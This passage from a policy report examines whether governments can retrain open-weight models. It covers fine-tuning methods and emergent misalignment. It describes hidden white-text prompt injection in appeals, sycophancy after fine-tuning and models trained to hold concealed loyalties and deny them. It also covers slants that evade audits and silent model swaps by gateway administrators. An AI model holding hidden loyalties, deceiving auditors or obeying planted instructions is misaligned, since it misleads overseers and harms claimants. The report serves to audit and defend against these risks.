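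A known weakness may be a more pressing concern for a ministry than a hypothetical secret. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that CAISI had planted in their tasks. In a benefits agency, someone could hide such an instruction in white text on page 40 of an appeal, and the model would then follow the writer's instructions instead of the agency's. This weakness also comes with the weights, but it varies between models. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2, although attacks developed specifically for the model did better. An agency can run such tests on its own copy before using it on claimants' files.

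## Can a government replace a developer's values by fine-tuning?

A government that holds a model's weights can change how the model answers certain kinds of questions, for as little as a thousand dollars in computing. The clearest results concern political censorship. Researchers have not shown that the new values carry over to tasks unlike the training examples. The best-documented attempt also made the model less reliable in other ways, and repairing most of the damage took much more training.

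### Showing the model good answers

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good replies. Suppose the benefits agency wants summaries that report psychiatric evidence in full, and pairs old appeals with summaries that do this. For each word in a good summary, the training program finds the probability *p* that the model assigned to that word and calculates a penalty, called the loss, of −log *p*, using natural logarithms. If the model assigned "self-harm" a probability of 0.1 where the good summary uses the word, the loss for that word is 2.3. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total loss. Once the probability of "self-harm" has risen to 0.5, the loss for that word is 0.7.

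The model learns only by imitating good summaries, so it may copy their length and stock phrases as readily as their attention to evidence. The method can also damage other skills. Chen and colleagues, who retrained Alibaba's Qwen models for Thomson Reuters, left out a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning because it tends to make models forget quickly, even when the examples cover many subjects. A small agency would probably still start with this method, since its own caseworkers can write the examples.

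### Comparing a good answer with a bad one

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. For each request, the agency needs a better reply and a worse one, and the training program minimises this loss:

L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(w | x) / π₀(w | x) ) − log( π(l | x) / π₀(l | x) ) ] )

x is the request, w is the preferred reply (the winner) and l is the rejected one (the loser). π(w | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole reply w given x, and π₀(w | x) is the same probability under a copy of the model frozen before training. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become during training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the same curve that turns a reward model's scores into a probability. β is a positive number that the developer chooses, and L is the loss.

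At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the full summary of the appeal twice as likely, and the summary that omits the psychiatrist's letter half as likely. The bracket is then log 2 − log ½, or 1.39. With β at 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With β at 2, the same change lowers the loss to 0.06. Moving the model further from the frozen copy can then reduce the loss only slightly, so a high β limits how much training changes the model.

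The formula depends only on the gap between the two replies, so the loss can be low even when the model writes the good reply less often than before. If the good summary becomes half as likely and the bad one an eighth as likely, the bracket is again 1.39 and the loss is just as low. Chen and colleagues guard against this by adding the supervised loss on the preferred reply. They also average the logarithms over the length of each reply, since long replies would otherwise count for more.

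An agency can produce these pairs in the course of its work. When a caseworker corrects a summary the model wrote, the corrected version becomes w and the original becomes l.

### Training on written principles

Someone could read ten thousand such pairs and still struggle to say what values they teach. Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, instead starts from a written list of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that this makes the values easier for the public to understand and debate than the "opaque choices" of hired reviewers. It also describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had helped write. The model performed at least as well as one trained on the company's own principles.

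The principles still have to become training data. In one approach, a person or a model rewrites each answer to fit the principles, and the rewritten and original answers become a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO). In another, the model writes several replies to the same request, and a second model, the judge, scores each against a checklist derived from the principles. The training program makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the judge gives every reply the same score, the model learns nothing from that request.

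Chen and colleagues used both approaches, with a document called the Public AI Constitution. Their experts listed contested issues in more than 100 countries. Software then turned the issues and the constitution into specific rules, and people checked some of them. For example, when asked about Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women, the model must not refuse just because the subject is sensitive, and it must not claim that all of Turkish society holds a single position. The software also wrote questions designed to make the model break these rules, such as one from a student whose professor calls Turkey "barbaric".

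Anyone can read the constitution, but other companies' models did much of the work of applying it. Three open models rewrote answers and a further model judged them, so their developers' values had another way to influence the result. Chen and colleagues hope to use their own models as judges in future. The constitution is public in the sense that it is open to contributions and anyone may modify it, but seven of its fourteen authors also wrote the report on Thomson, and that report thanks six of the others as experts on the project. A government that adopted the constitution unchanged would be adopting principles largely drafted by a company and its advisers.

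### Training a small share of the weights

Fine-tuning does not have to touch most of the weights. A model stores them in large tables called matrices. One matrix might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67,108,864 numbers. Low-rank adaptation freezes this matrix, W, and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + B × A

With a rank of 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers. Their product has the same shape as W, but the program trains only 262,144 numbers, about 0.39% as many as W contains. This makes the adjustment less flexible, because it can combine only 16 independent patterns, while an unrestricted one could combine up to 8,192.

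Training only a small share of a model's weights mainly saves memory. A training program keeps several extra figures for every weight it adjusts, and a common setup needs about 16 bytes per adjusted weight in all. Training every weight of a model with 70 billion weights would take about 1,120 gigabytes. Training only 0.39% of them would take 140 gigabytes for the frozen weights and a little more than 4 for the trained ones, plus some working space. A city could rent a server large enough for that. The saving in time is much smaller, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. Good examples and people who know how to test the result will often cost more than the chips.

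Low-rank adaptation also leaves the developer's weights intact, so removing B × A restores the original model and all its behavior. Chen and colleagues tried the technique when training their model in a new field and found that it protected general skills but weakened the new learning to a similar extent. They trained all the weights instead.

### LLaMandement and R1 1776

A French ministry was fine-tuning models before the current interest in sovereign AI. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier et al., 2024) describes the tax directorate's Llama-based tool for summarising amendments. All 28 authors worked for the French state, at the directorate, DINUM or the government's legal information service, so civil servants can evidently do this kind of fine-tuning themselves.

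LLaMandement is weaker evidence about values, because its purpose was to teach Llama a task. A model can learn to summarise amendments in correct administrative French and still keep whatever political leanings it had. The task is well suited to testing for such leanings, since every amendment comes from a member of some party. A tester could give the model the same amendment twice, with signatories from the left and then from the right, and compare the summaries. General bias tests, which mostly cover social groups, could miss this kind of difference.

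The American company Perplexity tried to change a model's values directly by retraining DeepSeek's R1 to remove its political censorship, and called the result R1 1776. According to *R1dacted*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. *R1dacted* reports that the retraining removed the censorship and preserved R1's reasoning ability. The wording is close to a company's description of its own product, and the claim would need to be confirmed with questions outside those 300 topics. A model could learn to discuss Tiananmen Square openly and still repeat an official line about a protest that was not on the list.

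Other groups reached similar results by editing or compressing R1's weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes models that answered politically sensitive questions and largely kept their benchmark scores. It concludes that R1's censorship can be removed but is not just a layer covering a neutral model. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safety refusals.

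Whoever removes a model's censorship also decides what replaces it. Perplexity named its model R1 1776, after the year of American independence, and chose the facts and framing of the new answers. A European foreign ministry that adopted the model would be replacing a Chinese developer's positions with those of an American developer.

### Thomson

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published the fullest public account of retraining for sovereignty. They retrained Qwen3.5-397B in three parts.

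The researchers dealt with values first. According to Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, they identified internal patterns associated with unwanted behaviour and adjusted the weights to weaken them. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model on pairs of replies in which the preferred one followed the constitution. Experts had written some of these pairs by correcting an early model's answers, both on ordinary subjects such as medicine and on disputes where states maintain official positions. This first part produced a complete model called Snowdon.

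The second part added knowledge. The team selected 200 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a collection of more than 19 trillion. About a third came from proprietary documents such as case law, regulatory filings and news. Another third was synthetic text based on those documents, and the rest was general material meant to keep the model from losing existing skills. It still lost many, so the team averaged its weights with those of the earlier copy, which restored most of them. In the third part, the team used preference training and judged replies to improve the model's legal, tax and research work, and applied the constitution again, producing the final model, Thomson.

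The three parts differ greatly in cost. Retraining the values took 210 chip-hours, while training Thomson itself took 87,842. Chen and colleagues put the final training run at under $450,000, or about $5 per chip-hour, so the chips for the value retraining would cost about $1,100. That figure leaves out the experts' work and probably many trial runs. The whole project cost about $40 million, most of it for research and engineering that the company expects to reuse. DINUM could easily afford the chips for Snowdon, but a programme on Thomson's scale would cost several times what the directorate committed to AI in three years.

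The value retraining changed the model's political answers. On Perspective Bench, which asks about geopolitical disputes, the score rose by roughly 75 points out of 100. Five models graded the answers, so the result depends on how those models rate balance. The retrained models also did much better than Qwen on Thomson Reuters' own test of political neutrality. The developers designed the constitution, the retraining and both tests, or worked with partners who did. Outsiders can check Snowdon, because the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab released the weights of *Snowdon1.0-Large* under the Apache 2.0 licence. However, the download page had an empty description and showed only 33 downloads over a month, so few people can have examined the model closely.

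### What the retraining damaged

Chen and colleagues report that Snowdon's general ability stayed within a point of Qwen's and that its refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points, but the results of their later tests are much less reassuring.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon (values retrained) | Thomson (fully retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Safety tests, all categories | 93.6 | 78.8 | 90.2 |
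| Safety tests, information reliability | 92.2 | 69.4 | 86.4 |
| Safety tests, handling of viewpoints | 94.0 | 75.3 | 90.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Legal tasks for agents | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

The reassuring figures came from short benchmarks that measure what a model can do under ideal prompting, and from one measure of refusals. The safety tests used 11,167 prompts, many of them misleading or hostile, and Snowdon failed about one in five. For a benefits agency, the most important result in the table is probably information reliability, which covers invented facts, unverifiable claims and false premises in the user's question. Snowdon's legal research reports show the same weakness, with the share of claims supported by their sources falling from 0.85 to 0.71. An agency that retrained a model to be even-handed about Taiwan might end up with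 one that invents facts, such as a date in an appeal.

The pass rate on the viewpoint-handling tests, which are about politics, fell by almost 19 points while the neutrality score rose by 34. This is puzzling, because the retraining was meant to improve how the model handles viewpoints. The constitution may explain part of the conflict. It penalises a model for evading controversial questions, whereas a grader that rewards staying out of politics would mark the model down for answering them. In that case, the two tests use different ideas of neutrality, and a ministry would have to choose between them before it could judge whether the retraining had worked. A single model, GLM-5.2, graded all the safety answers, and nobody compared its marks with those of human graders.

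The robustness score combines two tests. One is called Principal Hierarchy, which suggests that it examines whose instructions a model puts first. Chen and colleagues publish separate scores only for the other test, so the Principal Hierarchy scores have to be inferred from the totals. If the combined score is a simple average, the Principal Hierarchy score fell from about 81 to 33 after the value retraining and recovered only to about 63. The smaller model in the same family shows no comparable fall. Still, this test comes closer than any measure of political opinion to measuring loyalty, meaning how a model behaves when its principals conflict. Training the model to give more balanced opinions may have made it worse at following the right person.

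Further training repaired much of the damage. Thomson outperformed Qwen on the legal tasks and came within about three points of it on the safety tests overall. A government that paid only for the $1,100 stage would have had Snowdon, without these improvements.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can also make it more sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user) and less likely to refuse harmful requests. A caseworker who hints that she suspects fraud could then receive a summary that supports her suspicion. In the paper's experiments, adjusting the weights partly reversed both effects while preserving what the model had learned about its task.

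### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one bad habit can also spoil its behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it with examples such as code with security flaws. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

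The same researchers then adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more honest. Its honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, well above its starting level. But it still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, so a ministry that tested only for honesty would have wrongly concluded that the model was fixed.

Even a very small adjustment can have this effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that earlier studies produced it in several families of models, in some cases with a single rank-1 addition. For the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, that would mean training 16,384 numbers, or 0.02% of the matrix's entries.

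In later work, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, so a retrained model can do badly on some questions and normally on others. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. Narrow training did induce misalignment, but small changes in the training data made a large difference. A few good examples appeared to realign the model almost at once, but most of that effect depended on the length of the replies in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the same model.

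These findings conflict less than they appear to. Many teams have produced the effect, but its size seems to depend on details that nobody intended to matter. This is awkward for an agency because its files are full of such details. For example, refusal letters may be longer than approvals, or two offices may use different templates.

The experiments used deliberately bad examples, and carefully written summaries are much less likely to cause this kind of harm. The danger is greater when an agency trains on its archive. If staff under pressure to reject appeals spent years leaving out awkward medical evidence, a model trained on their summaries would learn to omit it too, and the experiments give some reason to fear that it would become less honest about other things. None of these studies used administrative records, so the size of this risk is unknown. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* proposes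 a check that an agency could copy, which is to train a second model on similar but harmless examples and compare both retrained models with the original on eight kinds of bad behaviour. Both have had the same amount of training, so any difference between them comes from the content of the examples.

### Different answers and different values

Fine-tuning has changed models' answers to contested political questions, often by a large margin. Saying that a government has replaced the developer's values is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model would also behave differently in situations the training examples didn't cover. A benefits agency cares more about the model's behavior in those situations than about its answers on geopolitics. For example, a model that has learned to discuss the Istanbul Convention fairly may still replace a psychiatrist's letter with a vague phrase and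 a helpline number.

There is some evidence that the original model continues to influence the retrained one. Zhang and colleagues recorded models' internal activity on test questions before the narrow training, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The developer's model thus affected which answers the new training changed. Hidden behaviour can survive safety training and is even harder to rule out.

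Chen and colleagues call alignment with their constitution "an aspiration rather than a solved problem" and acknowledge that they have no control over the data behind Qwen. They also argue that if an institution builds each new model from its own previous one, it will eventually matter very little that the first was built from someone else's weights. That may prove right for knowledge and style, but it is a guess for values, because every generation would inherit the previous one's weights, and they leave open whether repeated retraining accumulates improvements or errors.

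They add that a developer has little reason to make harmless traits difficult to remove. This is a fair point about most companies, but a weaker one about a developer whose government requires certain political positions. Still, nobody has shown that a developer deliberately made a released model resistant to retraining.

A ministry could answer more of this question than the published studies do by testing how a model handles conflicts between its principals. It could run the test on its own files, in the language its officials use, before and after retraining. The files should include subjects that the training examples left out. A better open model appears every few months, and the ministry would have to repeat the retraining and the test each time it switched models.

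## Could fine-tuning install loyalty to a person or party, and would anyone notice?

Researchers have given models a partisan slant with as few as 50 training examples, and the slant spread to subjects outside those examples. They have also built models that favour a particular country or politician but whose answers do not reveal the bias. These are laboratory results, and most concern answers to questions rather than administrative decisions. Whether anyone would notice such a change in a ministry's model depends on the kind of loyalty and on who may examine the weights and training records.

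### Three kinds of loyalty in a grant scheme

Suppose a transport ministry has money for 200 grants to towns and receives 1,000 applications. A model scores each application out of 100, and officials read them from the highest score down.

The model might have an openly stated duty to follow the government of the day. For example, if a new government has promised to help rural areas, the ministry might publish a rule that gives rural towns ten extra points and train the model to apply it. This is ordinary political responsiveness. A mayor whose town misses out can read the rule and challenge it, and the next government can repeal it. A published rule can still be unlawful, but publication lets the courts know that it exists. If the ministry announced that towns run by the opposition would lose ten points, a court would probably strike the rule down.

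The model might instead have an undisclosed partisan slant. For example, it might deduct two points when a town justifies a bus route with "climate justice" but none when another town justifies the same route with "lower fuel bills". Someone may have trained it to do this, or the ministry may have fine-tuned it on decisions from years when one party held office. The best and worst applications would get the same result anyway, but two points can decide the outcome for those near 200th place.

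A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to favour a particular person or group without users and overseers knowing. A model that scores grant applications could score almost all of them fairly but add points when a grant would help one party official's allies in a close election. If asked, it would deny favouring anyone. If it did this to two of 1,000 applications, a reviewer who reread 100 at random would have only a 19% chance of picking either of them.

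### The argument about a loyal AI workforce

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that rulers, even dictators, have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse, and that this spreads power through a society. Government employees use discretion in carrying out orders, and some refuse or report orders they consider illegitimate. Advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one leader, who would then no longer need anyone's cooperation. The researchers worry especially about bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

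They do not expect AI systems to obey leaders slavishly by default, because there will be pressure to make systems in government follow the law. But leaders would benefit from obedient systems and have the authority to demand them. It is also hard to specify when a system should refuse someone whose authority is legitimate, and an emergency would leave less time for scrutiny.

Like the military scenario in the same report, Forethought's argument assumes that AI is far stronger and that institutions deploy it widely. Administrative AI is not yet deployed that widely. Current assistants mostly draft, summarise, translate and search, while officials make the decisions. Officials used France's L'Assistant only lightly during its pilot. A French official who objects to an order can still refuse it, and the ministry cannot yet replace her with AI.

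The premise that a model can be made obedient is easier to accept, and it matters even while officials keep their jobs. A grants officer can refuse if her minister tells her to mark down opposition towns. If she instead receives a ranked list from a biased model, she has no order to refuse and may sign the decisions in good faith. Biased officials also differ from one another, so some of their errors cancel out across a department, whereas a single model would make the same error in every file.

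Another part of the argument could apply before AI replaces many people. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce laws selectively against opponents. A tax office that can examine only a few hundred complicated returns a year might examine thousands with AI, starting with the ones a minister cares about. The minister would need only a small willing team. The small time savings in L'Assistant's pilot do not suggest that this has happened in France. The agents in Japan's Gennai are closer to a system that would make it possible.

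### Training a model to lean left or right

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) measures how far training can move a model politically. The researchers had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six subjects, including immigration, race and science, and told it to avoid obvious party labels. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2, the model from which DINUM made Albert Light. Each fine-tuning run used about 1,000 of these answers, all on one subject and with one leaning.

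The researchers scored each model by subtracting the share of left-leaning answers from the share of right-leaning ones:

S = (share of answers leaning right) − (share leaning left)

A model that leans left in 60% of its answers, right in 10% and neither way in the rest scores −0.5. If training reverses those shares, the score becomes +0.5, a shift of 1. The largest possible shift is 2, from entirely left to entirely right. Right-leaning training shifted some scores by almost that much, most clearly for GPT-3.5's answers on the economy and inequality. Training on one subject also affected answers on others. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after right-leaning training on race.

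As few as 100 examples were enough to shift a model's political leaning across subjects, and there was still an effect when partisan examples made up only 2% of the training data, the equivalent of 100 decisions in a file of 5,000 past grant decisions. One weakness is that GPT-4 both wrote the answers and judged the results, although its judgments agreed well with those of three human annotators. The models are now old, but larger ones were easier to shift than smaller ones, so there was little reason to expect newer models to be harder to shift.

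A newer experiment used examples that hardly look political. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers written in dry academic prose. Each answer was factually defensible and got past moderation filters. Answers that favoured free markets moved the model to the right on criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it the other way. When the researchers asked the right-leaning model open questions about its views of various groups, 28% of its replies were extreme, compared with none from the original model.

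The researchers' training set most relevant to a government had 50 answers about hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflict, written in the style of a human-resources consultant. The answers tended to attribute individual complaints to problems in the system and to take the affected employee's side. Training on them moved the model to the left on other subjects, on average about 90% as far as training on 200 left-leaning economics answers did. A personnel department could easily assemble a similar set from its own guidance without intending to change the model's politics. Even the economics answers that the researchers wrote to be balanced moved GPT-4.1 to the right, because the model had started to the left of them.

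The effect was smaller on an open-weight model, Google's Gemma 3, which is an older model from the same family as the one Basel uses. The left-leaning economics answers moved it about half as far as they moved GPT-4.1, and the right-leaning ones about a fifth as far. On another test, made from American opinion surveys, GPT-4.1 also moved in the expected directions, but only slightly. Nobody asked either model to rank applications or summarise files, so it is unknown how much the slant would affect such work.

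OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 through its service, so a ministry can end up with a slanted assistant without owning the weights. Owning them adds a way to create a slant without any training. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used labelled material from the US Congress to find a pattern in Llama 3.1's internal calculations that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one text from each party, the pattern would correctly identify which was which about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing it while the model was writing changed the output. An administrator could do this in the software that runs the model, and an inspector who checked only the training examples would miss it.

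### Would officials notice a slant?

Standard quality tests would probably miss a loyalty installed by fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues found that their politically slanted models scored within one percentage point of the original model on a standard mathematics test, so a ministry that checked only whether its new model still performed well would approve it.

Officials may not notice either, especially if they agree with the slant. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research finding that people tend to take political bias that matches their own views as a sign of objectivity. A grants team that shares the minister's politics might therefore think a slanted ranking is objective. People in a town that loses out see only their own result, so they can't detect a pattern.

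A paired test could reveal a political slant, as with LLaMandement's summaries of amendments. The ministry would have the system score two versions of each application that differ only in political vocabulary. Suppose the slant is two points and the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of about ten points for other reasons. With 25 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 10/√25, or two points, so a two-point difference could easily be chance. With 400 pairs, the standard error is half a point, and the same difference is unlikely to be chance. The test requires permission to send many requests to the system exactly as officials use it, but not access to the weights.

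The ministry can also get a warning before training. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's instructions and asked it about other subjects. Its answers usually moved in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's, but less far. This check takes little compute, but it can miss shifts, because fine-tuning sometimes moved a model on subjects where the examples alone had little effect. Mixing in an equal amount of general training material removed most of the rightward shift but only about half of the leftward one.

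### Auditing for a hidden loyalty

Paired applications work less well against a secret loyalty, because the tester has to guess which detail to vary. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, but did not tell them what its hidden objective was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that the teams had different levels of access, and that reading the model's internal calculations could recover the objective, while asking the model directly did not work under realistic conditions.

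Four teams and one model are too few to give a success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and trained the models not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model repeatedly. It could make ten guesses each time, and the examination counted as a success if any guess was right.

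The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. The average success rate across all tools was only 22.2% on the hardest group of models. The investigator was a small model and a better one might succeed more often, but allowing it ten guesses was also generous.

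One of the hidden behaviours closely resembles favouritism in a grant scheme. The model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Talking to the model rarely exposed this, and neither did any of the tools that read its internal calculations. The investigator usually succeeded when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model then invented users who worked for Anthropic. An auditor could try the same method on the transport ministry's model and see whose applications it invents.

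Lamerton and Roger found in May 2026 that audits from outside detected little of a model's secret loyalty to a specific politician when the auditors didn't know which politician to look for. They had more success inspecting the training data.

### Inspecting the weights

Having the weights did not guarantee success in these audits. Tools for reading a model's internal calculations helped Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator with some models and hindered it with others. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to claim faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

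Comparing the suspect model with the version from before fine-tuning looks more promising than examining it on its own, as those tools did. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave both versions the same random web text and measured the average difference between their internal calculations. When they added this difference back into the fine-tuned model as it wrote, the model produced text resembling its training examples, even in reply to unrelated requests. An AI investigator with these results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only question the model, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

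A government that fine-tunes an open-weight model has both the original and the fine-tuned version, so it can make this comparison. The comparison would help less in detecting a loyalty that the original developer had installed, unless the developer had also published an earlier version. The trace also mostly disappeared when the training included unrelated material, which careful teams often include for good reasons. A faint trace would therefore not show that the model is free of a hidden loyalty, and the inspector would still need the training data.

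### Who does the inspecting?

Forethought recommends that independent auditors get access to the model's internals, its training data and ideally the training code with a detailed history of changes. A ministry that trained its own version could provide all of this for the changes it made, while a ministry that rents a model can provide only what the vendor allows. Owning the model therefore makes it easier for a government to find out what its own staff have done to it.

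The advantage depends on somebody being free to use it. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because it would take so much technical effort. A ministry's fine-tuned copy may have only a handful of people working on it and few outside users to notice odd behavior. The same team may keep the training records, and could lose them or give an inspector an incomplete set.

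An inspector of the transport ministry's model would have fewer suspects to check than an outside researcher, since only a few people stand to gain from the ranking. He would test the model by entering the names of the minister and her allies. If he works for the minister, he needs her permission to run the test, and she would be the first to read the result.

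## Who inside government can change what the model does?

A minister who wants the benefits agency's assistant to play down medical evidence could get a result similar to retraining it by having someone edit the system prompt, delete a tribunal ruling from the document store, or send the agency's requests to a weaker model. Each change can take minutes. The people able to make these changes are spread across the state's digital directorate, the ministry that uses the system, the cloud operator and their contractors.

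### Eight control points

The holders in this table are typical of a shared system like France's. The times are estimates and leave out any wait for approval.

| Control point | Usual holder | Time to take effect | Trace | Available with a rented model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Digital directorate; a ministry for its own applications | Minutes, or weeks with proper testing | Model list; configuration history | Yes, among the models on offer |
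| Storing the weights | Cloud operator or hosting team | Minutes to hours | A file that no longer matches the original | No |
| Approving fine-tuning data | The ministry that holds the files | Days to weeks | Training records; differences from the original weights | Only if the vendor allows fine-tuning |
| Writing the system prompt | The team that runs the application | The next conversation | Version history, if the team keeps one | Yes |
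| Selecting documents | Ministry or local office | Minutes to hours | Record of additions and deletions | Yes |
| Routing requests | Gateway administrators | Seconds to minutes | Configuration history; usage log | Yes |
| Setting filters | Application or gateway team | Minutes | Settings; count of blocked requests | Yes, on top of the vendor's own |
| Keeping logs | Application and gateway administrators | Immediately | A gap in the records | Yes, though the vendor may keep its own |

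In France, DINUM chooses the models on the shared gateway. It answers jointly to the prime minister and the minister for public action and accounts. The DINUM AI department that runs the gateway also coordinates the state's AI strategy and helps administrations with their projects.

Whoever stores the weights can replace the file with an altered one of the same name. A hash, a short code calculated from the file, changes if even one weight changes, so it exposes the swap if someone outside the hosting team recorded the original hash. The host may be another ministry. Schaer told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the interior ministry runs Pi, one of the state's two internal clouds. A social affairs ministry that put its model on Pi would depend on the interior ministry's technicians to leave the weights alone.

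Technical settings can also affect which documents the model reads. According to DINUM's *Guides pratiques*, L'Assistant gives the model short files whole but indexes long ones and retrieves passages from them. A sixty-page appeal may well count as long, in which case whoever sets the number of passages to retrieve helps determine whether the psychiatrist's letter reaches the model. L'Assistant searches the web with Brave Search, an American service, so a foreign company influences what the model reads even though the government hosts the model.

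A filter can act like a trained refusal. If the agency's technicians block any request that mentions self-harm, the caseworker gets no summary, even if the model would have written one. She would notice that, but she would be much less likely to notice a filter that removed the sentence about self-harm from a finished summary.

An organisation chart may not show who makes these changes, because ministries outsource much of their digital work. Schaer put the outsourced share at 50% to 80% depending on the ministry, and at 90% in some cases, although a 2023 circular rules out anything above 80%. A directorate may therefore own a setting that only a contractor's engineer knows how to change.

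### What a gateway administrator can do

The public documentation for OpenGateLLM, the software behind DINUM's Albert gateway, sets out these powers in detail. The description below covers the version documented in late 2025, and the developers may have changed the software since.

OpenGateLLM's *Role, permissions and rate limitings* lists four permissions: full administration, creating public document collections, reading performance figures and supplying models. An administrator combines permissions into a role, such as "Developer", and limits how many requests or how much text people with that role can send to each model. A limit of zero blocks their access to that model.

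If the benefits agency's applications share a role and depend on gpt-oss, an administrator could cut them off from it with a single command, while every other administration kept its access. The agency's requests would fail, and its developers would soon complain. If the administrator instead changed which model a general label such as "openweight-medium" refers to, requests would still work. The summaries might get worse, but the developers would have no error message to investigate.

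Managing users, roles and access keys requires the full administration permission, according to OpenGateLLM's *Identity and Access Management*. The roles do not separate clerical work from control over models, so a technician who only needs to open accounts for new staff can also cut off a ministry's access.

The gateway's configuration file contains a master key, a password that carries every permission. Administrators cannot restrict or delete it as they would an ordinary user's key. The software also uses it to encrypt all the other keys, so replacing it means updating those too, which gives a team a reason to put off the change after a colleague leaves. If several people share the master key, a record of its use may not identify which of them was responsible.

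The same file determines which model or models each name refers to. In a sample file in OpenGateLLM's *Configuration*, the model users would know as "albert-testbed" is a very small version of Google's Gemma. A name can also refer to a model on the government's machines, a rented one from OpenAI or Mistral, or several models at once. When there are several, the gateway picks one at random by default. The developers recommend that these be exactly the same model, but the software requires only that they be of the same type. Two caseworkers could therefore send the same appeal to the same model name and receive summaries from different models.

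Users have limited means of checking that a model is what its label says. DINUM's *Modèles (liste)* explains how a programmer can look up each model's identifier, type, owner and maximum text length. The sample configuration file has an optional owner line, filled in as "Me", so the owner's name seems to be whatever an administrator types. DINUM publishes a catalogue of its models and their labels, and nothing suggests that it has misnamed any, but a user who wanted to verify the catalogue would have to trust the administrators.

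The documented API settings let gateway administrators control models, routing, access and searches, but not system prompts, content filters or fine-tuning. A government would normally manage those in its applications or in separate tools. The usage log is on by default, but anyone who can edit the settings file can turn it off.

### What the public record leaves out

Anyone can follow changes to the gateway's open-source code, listed on code.gouv.fr as *etalab-ia/OpenGateLLM*, but the code does not show how DINUM has configured the gateway or who holds its master key. DINUM could also run a modified copy without publishing the changes.

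Less is clear about L'Assistant, which far more officials will use directly. DINUM's *Feuille de route*, its list of planned and completed features, records that since March 2026 users have been able to create projects with their own system prompts. L'Assistant almost certainly has a shared prompt that applies to everyone as well, but the list does not cover who may edit it or whether a second person must approve changes. The state has published the code of an AI chatbot in La Suite, its set of office tools, as *suitenumerique / conversations* on code.gouv.fr. L'Assistant may well be built on this code, but the code would at most contain a default prompt, and DINUM could be running a different one.

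The state's main review of digital projects would not catch a changed prompt either. DINUM has to approve the launch of large projects, and it publishes about twenty opinions a year. Schaer told the inquiry that the threshold for this review had risen from €9 million to €15 million, with a separate threshold of €2 million a year for software that ministries rent online. L'Assistant's reported cost of about €700,000 is well below both, and editing a prompt costs almost nothing. DINUM will start to look at major changes to existing products, and the prime minister can order an audit of any project under way, but somebody would first have to suspect that the prompt had changed.

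### One line and fifty million messages

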